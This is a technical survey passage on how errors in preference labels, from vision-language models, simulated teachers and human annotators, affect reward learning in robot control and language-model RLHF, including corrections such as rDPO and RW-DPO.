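*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input. The model receives two images and a description of the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole", and chooses which image is closer to the goal. On all seven simulated tasks, the models (Gemini-Pro for six and GPT-4V for one) tended to be more accurate when the images showed very different amounts of progress. The trend was clearest for balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer and pushing a football into a goal. Agents trained on the models' choices matched or beat agents trained on labels from the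 true reward on six of the seven tasks (five runs each).

Li and colleagues looked at what such errors do to the agent. They used three sizes of the Qwen2.5-VL model, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and compared each with a teacher that made the same share of errors at random. A CartPole return is better the closer it is to zero:

| Task and teacher | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with random errors at the same rate |
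|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 30% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model got nearly half the CartPole labels wrong, yet the agent trained on its labels did far better than the one trained on labels with random errors. Li and colleagues explain that the model's errors were mostly on pairs of images with the pole at almost the same angle.

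Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 pairs, and in 900 of them the two options are nearly identical. The teacher guesses on those and judges the other 100 correctly, so about 45% of the labels are wrong. The agent still has 100 correct labels on the pairs that matter. If errors were spread at random over all the pairs at the same rate, the 1,000 labels would carry about as much information as 10 correct ones.

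But labels from an AI model beat labels with random errors in only two of the table's six comparisons, and on CartPole those from both larger models did worse than random errors at the same rate. The larger models also had only one run each, so the results can't show whether patterned errors from an AI model are generally less harmful than random ones. On Soccer, no agent solved the task, and the agent taught by the 32B model scored higher than the one taught by the 72B model, even though the 32B model made more mistakes.

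Some of the models' errors involved dissimilar images. In one Soccer example, the ball was already in the goal, but the model treated it as out of view and preferred the other image. If a teacher regularly made this mistake, the reward model could learn to penalize scoring.

### Telling guesses from repeated mistakes

Asking an AI model the same question twice can help show what kind of error it is making. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the positions of a robot arm and its target as text. When the model labelled clips for PEBBLE on Button Press, only 58.2% of its labels agreed with the true reward. The researchers attribute the low agreement to *query ambiguity*. Early in training, both clips usually show a robot failing, and it is hard to say which failure is better.

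They then repeated each query with the clips in the opposite order, and discarded the pair if the model no longer preferred the same clip. Agreement rose to 64.8%. Their full method also has the model write an imagined clip that does better than the one it preferred, and uses the two as an extra labelled pair. This raised agreement on the sampled pairs to 72.3%, partly because the agent improved and produced clips that were easier to tell apart.

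The full method discarded 36.7% of the pairs on Button Press, about as many as it would if the model guessed on 73% of pairs and judged the rest correctly. The model would then contradict itself on half of its guesses, and 71% of the remaining labels would be right, close to the 72.3% observed. On Door Open, the same calculation predicts 70%, but only 65.2% were right. The model must therefore also have repeated some mistakes when the order changed, and asking twice can't remove those.

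Tu and colleagues found that discarding the inconsistent pairs worked better than marking them as ties. Ties were useful in B-Pref, but its Equal teacher declares a tie only when the true rewards are close. An AI model may label a pair inconsistently because it misinterprets two clips that are quite different, and a tie would then wrongly train the reward model to score them equally.

Even with imperfect labels, the method did about as well overall as PEBBLE did with an error-free simulated teacher, across eight robot-arm tasks with 2,000 queries and five runs each. Success rates fell sharply without the imagined clips.

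*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) applies RIME's two thresholds to labels from a vision-language model, but sends some of the pairs between the thresholds to a person to label. On five robot-arm tasks, this matched or beat existing methods with up to half as many human labels.

However, the method has the same weakness as RIME. A pair falls between the thresholds when the AI model's label clearly contradicts the reward model. If the reward model rates both options about equally likely to be preferred, either label has a divergence of about 0.69, which will normally count as clean. People would therefore rarely see the pairs on which the reward model is least certain and their help is most needed.

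### Using the labels only as hints

Another approach is to limit what wrong labels can do, whatever their pattern. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep a true reward of 1 for completing the task and use the AI model's labels only to guide the agent towards it. They train a reward model $\hat r$ on the labels and turn it into a potential,

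$$\Phi(s)=\frac{0.9}{1+e^{-\hat r(s)}}$$

which they set to 0 in every state that ends the task. At each step the agent receives an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, the potential shaping that Skalse and Abate showed leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Over a whole attempt these extras add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. That sum is the same whatever the agent does, so even a completely wrong potential can't change which policy is best. The factor of 0.9 keeps the last step worthwhile, because the agent loses at most 0.9 of potential when it finishes and gains a reward of 1.

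In the Soccer example, an agent trained directly on the faulty labels might learn to keep the ball out of the goal. With shaping, scoring would still be the best policy. Müller and Kudenko can therefore use small, cheap models as teachers. They report faster learning on simulated robot-arm and kitchen tasks.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a potential that consistently points the wrong way could still lead the agent away from its first success and make learning slower than with no guidance. The method also needs a reliable signal that the task is complete, which is easy to provide for a task such as getting a ball into a goal but not for one such as driving smoothly.

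## Do simulated teachers err the way real people do?

Most of the comparisons between preference-based algorithms used simulated teachers. Those results are useful to anyone planning to use human teachers only if human labels affect the algorithms in much the same way as simulated ones.

In an early comparison from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on labels from people and on labels from an error-free program. On eight simulated robot tasks, they trained one agent with 700 human labels and others with 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones. Depending on the task, a human label was anywhere from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. If random slips were the only difference, this ratio (3,300/5,500 = 0.6) would mean that people flip about 11% of labels, since $(1-2\times0.11)^2$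 is about 0.6. That is close to the 10% that B-Pref's Mistake teacher flips.

However, some of the results don't look like slips. On Ant, the four-legged robot, human labels worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it seldom learns that overtaking earns points. The human teachers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the game's real score. In Qbert, the agent taught by people never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

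Each human result came from a single run, while the simulated results were averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Any one difference between the human and simulated results could be due to chance.

### Fifty people per pair

Three of the researchers who reran B-Pref later ran a much larger test. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. They used a version of PEBBLE whose reward model also learns how the environment responds to actions.

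The researchers collected judgements in ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the most common answer became the label. They dropped a pair if the most common answer was "cannot tell". They repeated the training ten times, each time with a different random sample of 100 of the remaining pairs. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements. The simulated teacher was an oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

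The table gives average normalized returns over the ten runs:

| Stage of training | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

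The first round is the fairest comparison because both teachers judged the same clips. After that, the agents behaved differently, so their teachers saw different clips.

Human labels led to better agents in the first round, and Metcalf and colleagues think this was because people marked some pairs as ties, which the oracle never did. B-Pref's results support this explanation, since its Equal teacher, which also declares ties, often did better than the oracle. People and the oracle gave the same label for 71% of pairs on stand, 75% on walk and 58% on run. Every human tie counts as a mismatch, so people were not necessarily wrong on the rest. If the 42% of pairs that didn't match on run had all been random flips, the human labels would have carried only about 3% as much information as clean ones.

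The early advantage did not last, and over the ten rounds agents taught by the two kinds of teacher performed almost equally well. A gap appeared after the questions stopped, when the agents trained for another 310,000 steps on a fixed reward model. On the stand task, the agent taught by the oracle then averaged 0.96, compared with 0.61 for the one taught by people.

### Why did human teaching fall behind?

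Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people judge clips poorly once the agent is nearly competent. Early in training, one clip may show the robot on its back and the other half upright. Later, both show it standing, and the difference in reward may come from a slight stoop. The reward model then learns too little from people to guide the agent through the final improvements. Li and colleagues simulated teachers with the same weakness, who err on similar clips.

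Some of the study's other results don't fit this explanation well. People agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first, although harder judgements should have made them agree less. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Agreement between people and the oracle fell in the last two rounds on walk but rose slightly on stand, where the final gap was largest.

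People may instead have shared a standard that differed from the reward function. The robot that people taught to walk was actually running, since both feet left the ground. A majority vote among 50 people also removes most random errors. If each person picks the better of two clips 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people share.

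Showing the same people both finished agents would help decide between the two explanations. If they thought the oracle's agent stood better, their labels had failed to convey what they wanted. If they preferred their own agent, the reward function was a poor measure of what they meant by standing.

Strong agreement among people did not identify the most useful labels either. Using the first round's data, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100:

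| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Only 173 pairs were available, so the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement groups shared 27 pairs. On two of the three tasks, training on the high-agreement pairs gave worse results than training on a random selection, probably because people agree most on obvious pairs. A reward model trained only on obvious pairs learns little about close decisions.

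### Does a simulated teacher need to be realistic?

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call B-Pref a promising step but object that its irrational teachers aren't based on human data or on research into cognitive biases. They argue that a realistic model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. For example, an expert can judge situations that a novice can't, a doctor may assess an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anyone's energy and motivation can change during a session.

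The rise in agreement from 0.1 to 0.45 supports the point about change over time. A B-Pref teacher's β and slip rate stay the same from the first question to the last.

The main argument for simulation, and the one that led to B-Pref, is that labels cost little and the true reward is known. Metcalf and colleagues used 280,000 human judgements to test just one algorithm on three tasks with one robot. They conclude that simulated teachers are suitable for developing algorithms and testing their components, but that researchers should also measure the quality of their human labels.

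Lindner and El-Assady want better models of people, partly so that researchers can use simulation to test small changes to an algorithm without a new user study. But nobody yet knows what to put in such a model. Lindner and El-Assady list 18 open research questions, such as which personality traits affect feedback and whether changes in a person's feedback are predictable.

### Do people judge the reward or the decisions?

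B-Pref's teachers all judge a clip by the reward earned during it, even when they forget part of it or make a slip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, the amount of return that the agent gave up by not acting optimally. In an environment without chance, the regret of a segment is

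$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return that an agent could still get from state $s$. The preference formula keeps its Boltzmann shape but uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in summed reward, so the segment with less regret is more likely to win.

The two models can give opposite answers. In an example based on one by Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. Another starts close to a wall and swerves away with a scrape. Say that a crash costs 10 and a scrape costs 2:

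| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return at the start | 0 | −2 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best possible return from the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0 |

With β = 1, a teacher who judges by summed reward prefers the first car 88% of the time. A teacher who judges by regret almost always prefers the second, as most people probably would. An algorithm that assumes summed reward will treat these sensible labels as errors, and the errors will be systematic.

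Regret may also explain the result in Enduro. A car catching up with another has not yet earned any points, but it is in a better position than before, and people gave it credit for that.

When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected return with that of the best action. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. This version of the model assumes that people ignore luck when judging decisions, which they may not always do.

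To test the model on people, the researchers taught participants the rewards in a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and asked them to compare short routes. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people. The regret model predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. The regret model assigned the choices people made a geometric mean probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward.

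The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did, and with 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the labels specifically to improve the summed-reward model's performance, and without them it did worse than a random policy.

Summed reward also has a problem that more labels can't solve. If a delivery van loses 1 for every step, its best policy is to finish quickly. If every step's reward rises by 2, the van gains 1 per step and its best policy is to never finish. But the totals of any two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so a teacher who judges by summed reward gives the same labels as before. Regret-based labels would change because the best actions have changed. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based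 labels on all possible pairs are enough to recover the optimal policies, while labels based on summed reward may not be. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing endings that depended on how the agent behaved.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The reward model then learns each action's *advantage*, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. If it learns this perfectly, the mistake does no harm, because an agent can reach the maximum total of 0 only by acting optimally. But comparing clips of equal length can't show whether the same constant has been added to every value. If the learned values are all slightly too high, the van can earn reward by driving in circles.

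The regret model also has drawbacks. The algorithm has to re-estimate the best possible returns as its reward model changes, and the teacher has to recognize good decisions, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task.

### What teachers believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people instead imagine what this particular agent would do. For example, suppose a road along a cliff saves a car time worth 5 points, but a fall loses 100. A teacher who thinks the car has a 1% chance of falling expects to lose 1 point from falls, so they label the cliff road as better. A teacher with the same goal who thinks the chance is 10% expects to lose 10 points, so they label the longer road as better.

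They tested this idea with people who compared clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each participant then judged 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other showed more cautious driving, and both were legal. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

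Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the stronger preference for cautious driving about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect could be different for less confident answers.

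Dandekar and colleagues simulated how a teacher's mistaken beliefs can affect the agent. They trained agents in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, using labels from simulated teachers with different beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, a teacher who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for one who expected random moves half the time. When half the moves were random, a teacher who knew this produced −7.36, compared with −8.45 for one who expected none. But an accurate belief wasn't always best, since with 10% random moves, the teacher who expected none produced a higher return than the one who was right (3.11 against 1.47).

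B-Pref's teachers have no beliefs about the agent, so they can't reproduce this effect. In ordinary training the effect might change over time, since someone who has watched a robot fall for an hour could keep preferring clips of cautious movement after the robot has learned to balance.

### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people's labels fit the model better, rather than changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using the delivery game and a similar game set in space. They taught every participant the true rewards, so that any change in the labels would come from how people judged the clips and not from a change in their goal.

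In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's summed reward or regret. In others, participants learned to work out one of these quantities, or the researchers simply changed the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage judgements by summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" judgements by regret. The table gives the percentage of labels that agreed with the intended model, first without and then with the intervention:

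| Intervention | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

All four gains for summed reward were statistically significant, but only the first two gains for regret were. The tests treated each label as independent, although nearly 500 labels came from ten people, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

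Without any intervention, people's labels agreed more with regret than with summed reward in every experiment, which supports Knox and colleagues' earlier finding. This agreement also left less room for the regret training to help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the training failed to carry over to the new game because calculating regret tired people out. Participants trained on regret did find it harder to focus than those trained on summed reward, but they rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

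Labels that fit the model better don't necessarily lead to a better reward. In the same game, training people to judge by summed reward raised their labels' agreement with the summed-reward model by 22 points, yet the learned rewards performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from summed-reward labels. Participants also found the summed-reward rule less convincing, rating their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule.

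Showing people the quantity requires the true reward, which a designer normally doesn't have. Training people in a practice game and changing the question both work without it, and changing the question takes almost no effort. But the wording can have unexpected effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people's labels significantly towards regret instead.

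### Which results should carry over to people?

None of these studies trained several algorithms with both human and simulated teachers, so there is little direct evidence on whether the algorithm that performs best with one kind of teacher also performs best with the other. Metcalf and colleagues compared teachers but used only one algorithm.

Large differences between algorithms should carry over best from simulated teachers to people when they come from how an algorithm explores or reuses data, at least early in training. Choosing better first clips or relabelling old experience helps for reasons that have little to do with who gives the labels. Human and oracle teaching also led to nearly the same returns on all three walker tasks while the teacher was still being asked questions. SDP and RIME also outperformed PEBBLE in small tests with people.

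Final scores are less likely to carry over from simulated teachers to real people, because human and simulated teaching differed most after the last round. When two nearly competent agents are trained by an oracle, a small difference in their scores is therefore weak evidence of which would do better with people. The number of labels an algorithm needs may also change, since people declare ties and an oracle hardly ever does.

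Rankings of methods for filtering out wrong labels are doubtful if the tests used only labels flipped at random. People share standards and beliefs, so they often deviate from the reward function in the same way, and a filter that removes isolated errors may miss these shared ones. Results from tasks where success comes late or ends the run also need checking with people, because summed reward and regret are most likely to give different rankings in such tasks.

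Simulated teachers are therefore most useful for narrowing a long list of algorithms to a few, which researchers can then test with people. Comparing two algorithms on one task, with five runs each and 1,000 human labels per run, takes 10,000 labels, or about 14 hours of work at five seconds per label.

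## How do errors in human preferences affect language models?

Preference labels are a standard way to make language models more helpful and less harmful. A person, usually called an *annotator*, reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better one. Training starts from a *reference model*, which can already answer questions, and uses one of two methods.

The first route resembles the method of Christiano and colleagues. A reward model $r(x,y)$ learns from the labels to score a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal result is

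$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula shows how training can magnify an error. If three out of four annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one, the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 infers a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. With λ = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Unless the reference model strongly favoured the correct answer, the trained model will almost never give it, even though a quarter of the annotators preferred it.

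The second route, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. It rearranges the formula to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities, and $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The predicted lead of response 1 is then

$$d=\lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

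and training minimizes the usual Bradley-Terry loss on $d$. (Papers on DPO write β for λ, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

Some problems in robot control don't arise with language models. A response usually counts as a single action, so judging by regret gives the same preference as judging by reward. But nobody knows the true reward, so researchers use a stand-in, such as a large reward model or an AI judge. The labels also come from many people, and often only one of them labels a given pair of responses.

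### How often do annotators agree?

Researchers can't count wrong labels without a true reward, so they measure how often people agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and agreement was higher on law than on the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs, above the 60–75% range it cites for comparison. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that 50 people agreed with the recorded labels in HH-RLHF, an older public dataset of chatbot conversations, only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

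To see what these figures could mean, suppose that every pair has a correct answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability ε. Two annotators then agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$:

| Agreement | 80% | 71.4% | 63% | 56.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied error rate | 11% | 17% | 25% | 33% |

These are rough conversions. They count differences in taste as errors and miss every mistake that annotators share.

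People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators could exist even if they all wanted the same thing.

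Collecting several labels per pair reduces independent errors. If each annotator is independently wrong 17% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 8% of the time with three annotators and 4% with five. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used three to five annotators for each pair, and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions.

Errors are more common in some preference pairs than in others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found noise in public preference datasets regardless of the source of the labels, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about a response or when responses were similar in quality.

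### What happens when researchers flip the labels?

Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five runs) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion parameters, three runs), on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average margin by which the models scored the preferred response above the other shrank much sooner, halving by 16% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

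The flip-rate algebra explains most of this difference, because random flips shrink the inferred gaps without changing the order. If a model fits the observed rates exactly, a gap of 3 shrinks by half when 15% of labels are flipped, and a very small gap shrinks by half at 25%. DeBERTa's result falls within this range, but Gemma's doesn't, so Gemma, the larger network, must have done something other than fit the observed rates.

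The smaller leads matter once the scores guide a language model. Wu tested this with *best-of-N* selection, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses. Selection improved quality less as the share of swapped labels rose, and not at all at 50%. Yet every reward model's scores for the selected responses kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a designer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the results don't reveal any errors in HH-RLHF itself.

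When preference labels contain no real signal, a reward model can rely on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested another reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark where random guessing scores about 0.5. Accuracy was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.757 with half the labels replaced by random ones (making roughly a quarter of all labels wrong), and 0.532 with all of them random. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

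Which pairs had wrong labels also mattered in Wu's tests. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. This is surprising because a wrong label on an obvious pair has a larger effect on a reward model. But it resembles what Li and colleagues found on HalfCheetah, where errors on pairs that the reward model was unsure about harmed RIME most. Swapping every label in a group is also a systematic error, which real annotators would not make when guessing at close pairs.

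### Does more data make up for the noise?

The largest of these experiments, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measured how quality grows with the number of labels. A reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as a simulated teacher and compared 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, producing 300,000 labels. Smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these labels, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

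Their theory puts a ceiling on the average improvement over the reference model:

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, and $K$ limits how far the language model may move from the reference model. $M$ is the number of labels, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. When $K$ is large, quality should therefore grow very slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The same ceiling applies with or without noise.

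To add noise, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of them differ from the error-free ones. Quality still followed the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ trend, but less closely. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, the curve explained 95.1% of the variation in quality across ten dataset sizes, compared with 99.2% without noise. For one with 1.7 billion parameters, it explained 96.3% with noise and 98.9% without.

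A good fit shows that quality still grew as predicted, but the fit would be equally good if the whole curve were lower. The slow growth does suggest that random noise reduces quality only slightly at this scale. If 33.6% of the 300,000 labels had been flipped at random, the set would carry about as much information as 32,000 clean labels. That would lower $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 3.55 to 3.22, or 9%. By the same law, collecting ten times as many labels would raise it by only 9%.

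The errors in this experiment were also the easiest kind to overcome. They followed the formula that the reward models are based on, so most occurred when two responses were close in quality, and the better response was always more likely to be chosen. The result supports the idea that random errors average out, but the experiment didn't test errors that people share.

### Correcting for a known error rate

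Random flips at a known rate ε have an exact remedy, which weights the recorded label against its opposite. To derive the weights, let $L$ be the loss on the true preference and $L'$ the loss on its opposite, and give the recorded label a weight $a$ and the reversed label a weight $b$. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(aL+bL')+\varepsilon(aL'+bL)=\big[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b\big]L+\big[\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b\big]L'$$

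This equals the clean loss $L$ if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$a=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad b=-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

| Flip rate | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 |

Chowdhury and colleagues applied this correction to DPO in 2024. They called the method rDPO and proved an upper bound on the language model's error when the flip rate is known.

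Suppose the model correctly predicts a lead of 5 on many similar pairs and 20% of their labels are wrong. Under plain DPO, each wrong label pulls much harder than each correct one, so the average pull on the lead is −0.19 and the lead shrinks. With the correction, each correct label pulls the lead up by 0.340 and each wrong one pulls it down by 1.327. The average pull is then 0.8 × 0.340 − 0.2 × 1.327 = 0.007, the same as clean labels would give.

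But the correction gives each wrong label more influence on training than before, and relies on the correct labels of similar pairs to cancel that influence. A large network can avoid this cancellation by memorizing each pair separately. The corrected loss on a recorded label equals the plain loss minus $\varepsilon d/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. The corrected loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so the network can always reduce it by becoming more certain of every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

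Conservative DPO (cDPO), a 2023 method, uses label smoothing to account for flipped preference labels. At an assumed flip rate of 20%, it gives a weight of 0.8 to the recorded preference and 0.2 to the reverse. Training then stops strengthening the model's preference for the recorded winner once the model gives it an 80% chance of being the better response. This limits how firmly the model can memorize a wrong label, but it also weakens preferences that should be strong.

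A wrong estimate of the flip rate leaves some of the noise in place or overcorrects for it. If the algorithm assumes a rate of $\hat\varepsilon$ and the true rate is $\varepsilon$, the reverse of the true preference has an average weight of $(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$. Assuming 0.2 when the true rate is 0.3 gives a weight of 0.17, as if 17% of the labels were still wrong. Assuming 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1 gives −0.17, which makes the model too confident.

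Knowing the average error rate isn't enough if the rate varies between comparisons. Suppose annotators never err on short answers and err 40% of the time on long ones, for an average of 20%. Correcting for a 20% error rate makes the model overconfident about short answers and leaves the equivalent of a 33% error rate on long ones. If annotators are wrong about some type of comparison 70% of the time, the same correction still leaves 83% of the weight on the wrong answer.

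### Can an algorithm find the wrong labels?

More recent methods try to treat each comparison separately. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compare several of them with their own, RW-DPO:

| Method | Treatment of a doubtful label | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO (2024) | The same correction as for every other label | A known, constant flip rate |
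| Dr. DPO (2024) | None; it guards against the worst case over all labels | Limited noise overall |
| ROPO | Lowers its weight or drops it | A set share of labels to keep |
| FA-DPO | Estimates the chance of a flip from features such as length | Features that really explain the errors |
| PLC-DPO (2026) | Mixes it with its reverse by a fixed rule | The model's own predictions |
| RW-DPO (2026) | Keeps, weakens or reverses it | A first model that is mostly right |

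RW-DPO gives each comparison a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $P$ is the model's probability for the recorded preference, the chance of seeing that label is $wP+(1-w)(1-P)$. A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, a weight of one half makes the label irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. The algorithm starts with an ordinary DPO model, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. The margin by which the model favors one response over the other tends to grow during training, so the algorithm measures each margin relative to the typical spread. Otherwise, it would reject more and more labels as the model became confident.

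Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can find. Suppose an algorithm knows the true gap $d$ between two responses, and a flip is as likely as not. From a single label, it will still misjudge whether a flip occurred with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

A careful annotator sometimes prefers the worse of two close responses, and that label looks the same as an accidental flip. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this happens 27% of the time when the gap in reward is 1 and 5% of the time when it is 3. A filter can find every flip among $n$ comparisons only if the gaps are around $\ln n$ or larger, which is 12.6 for 300,000 labels. Under the same model, the experts who agreed on 71.4% of research reports behaved as if the typical gap were about 1.6, so a filter can at best find flips on pairs where one response is clearly better.

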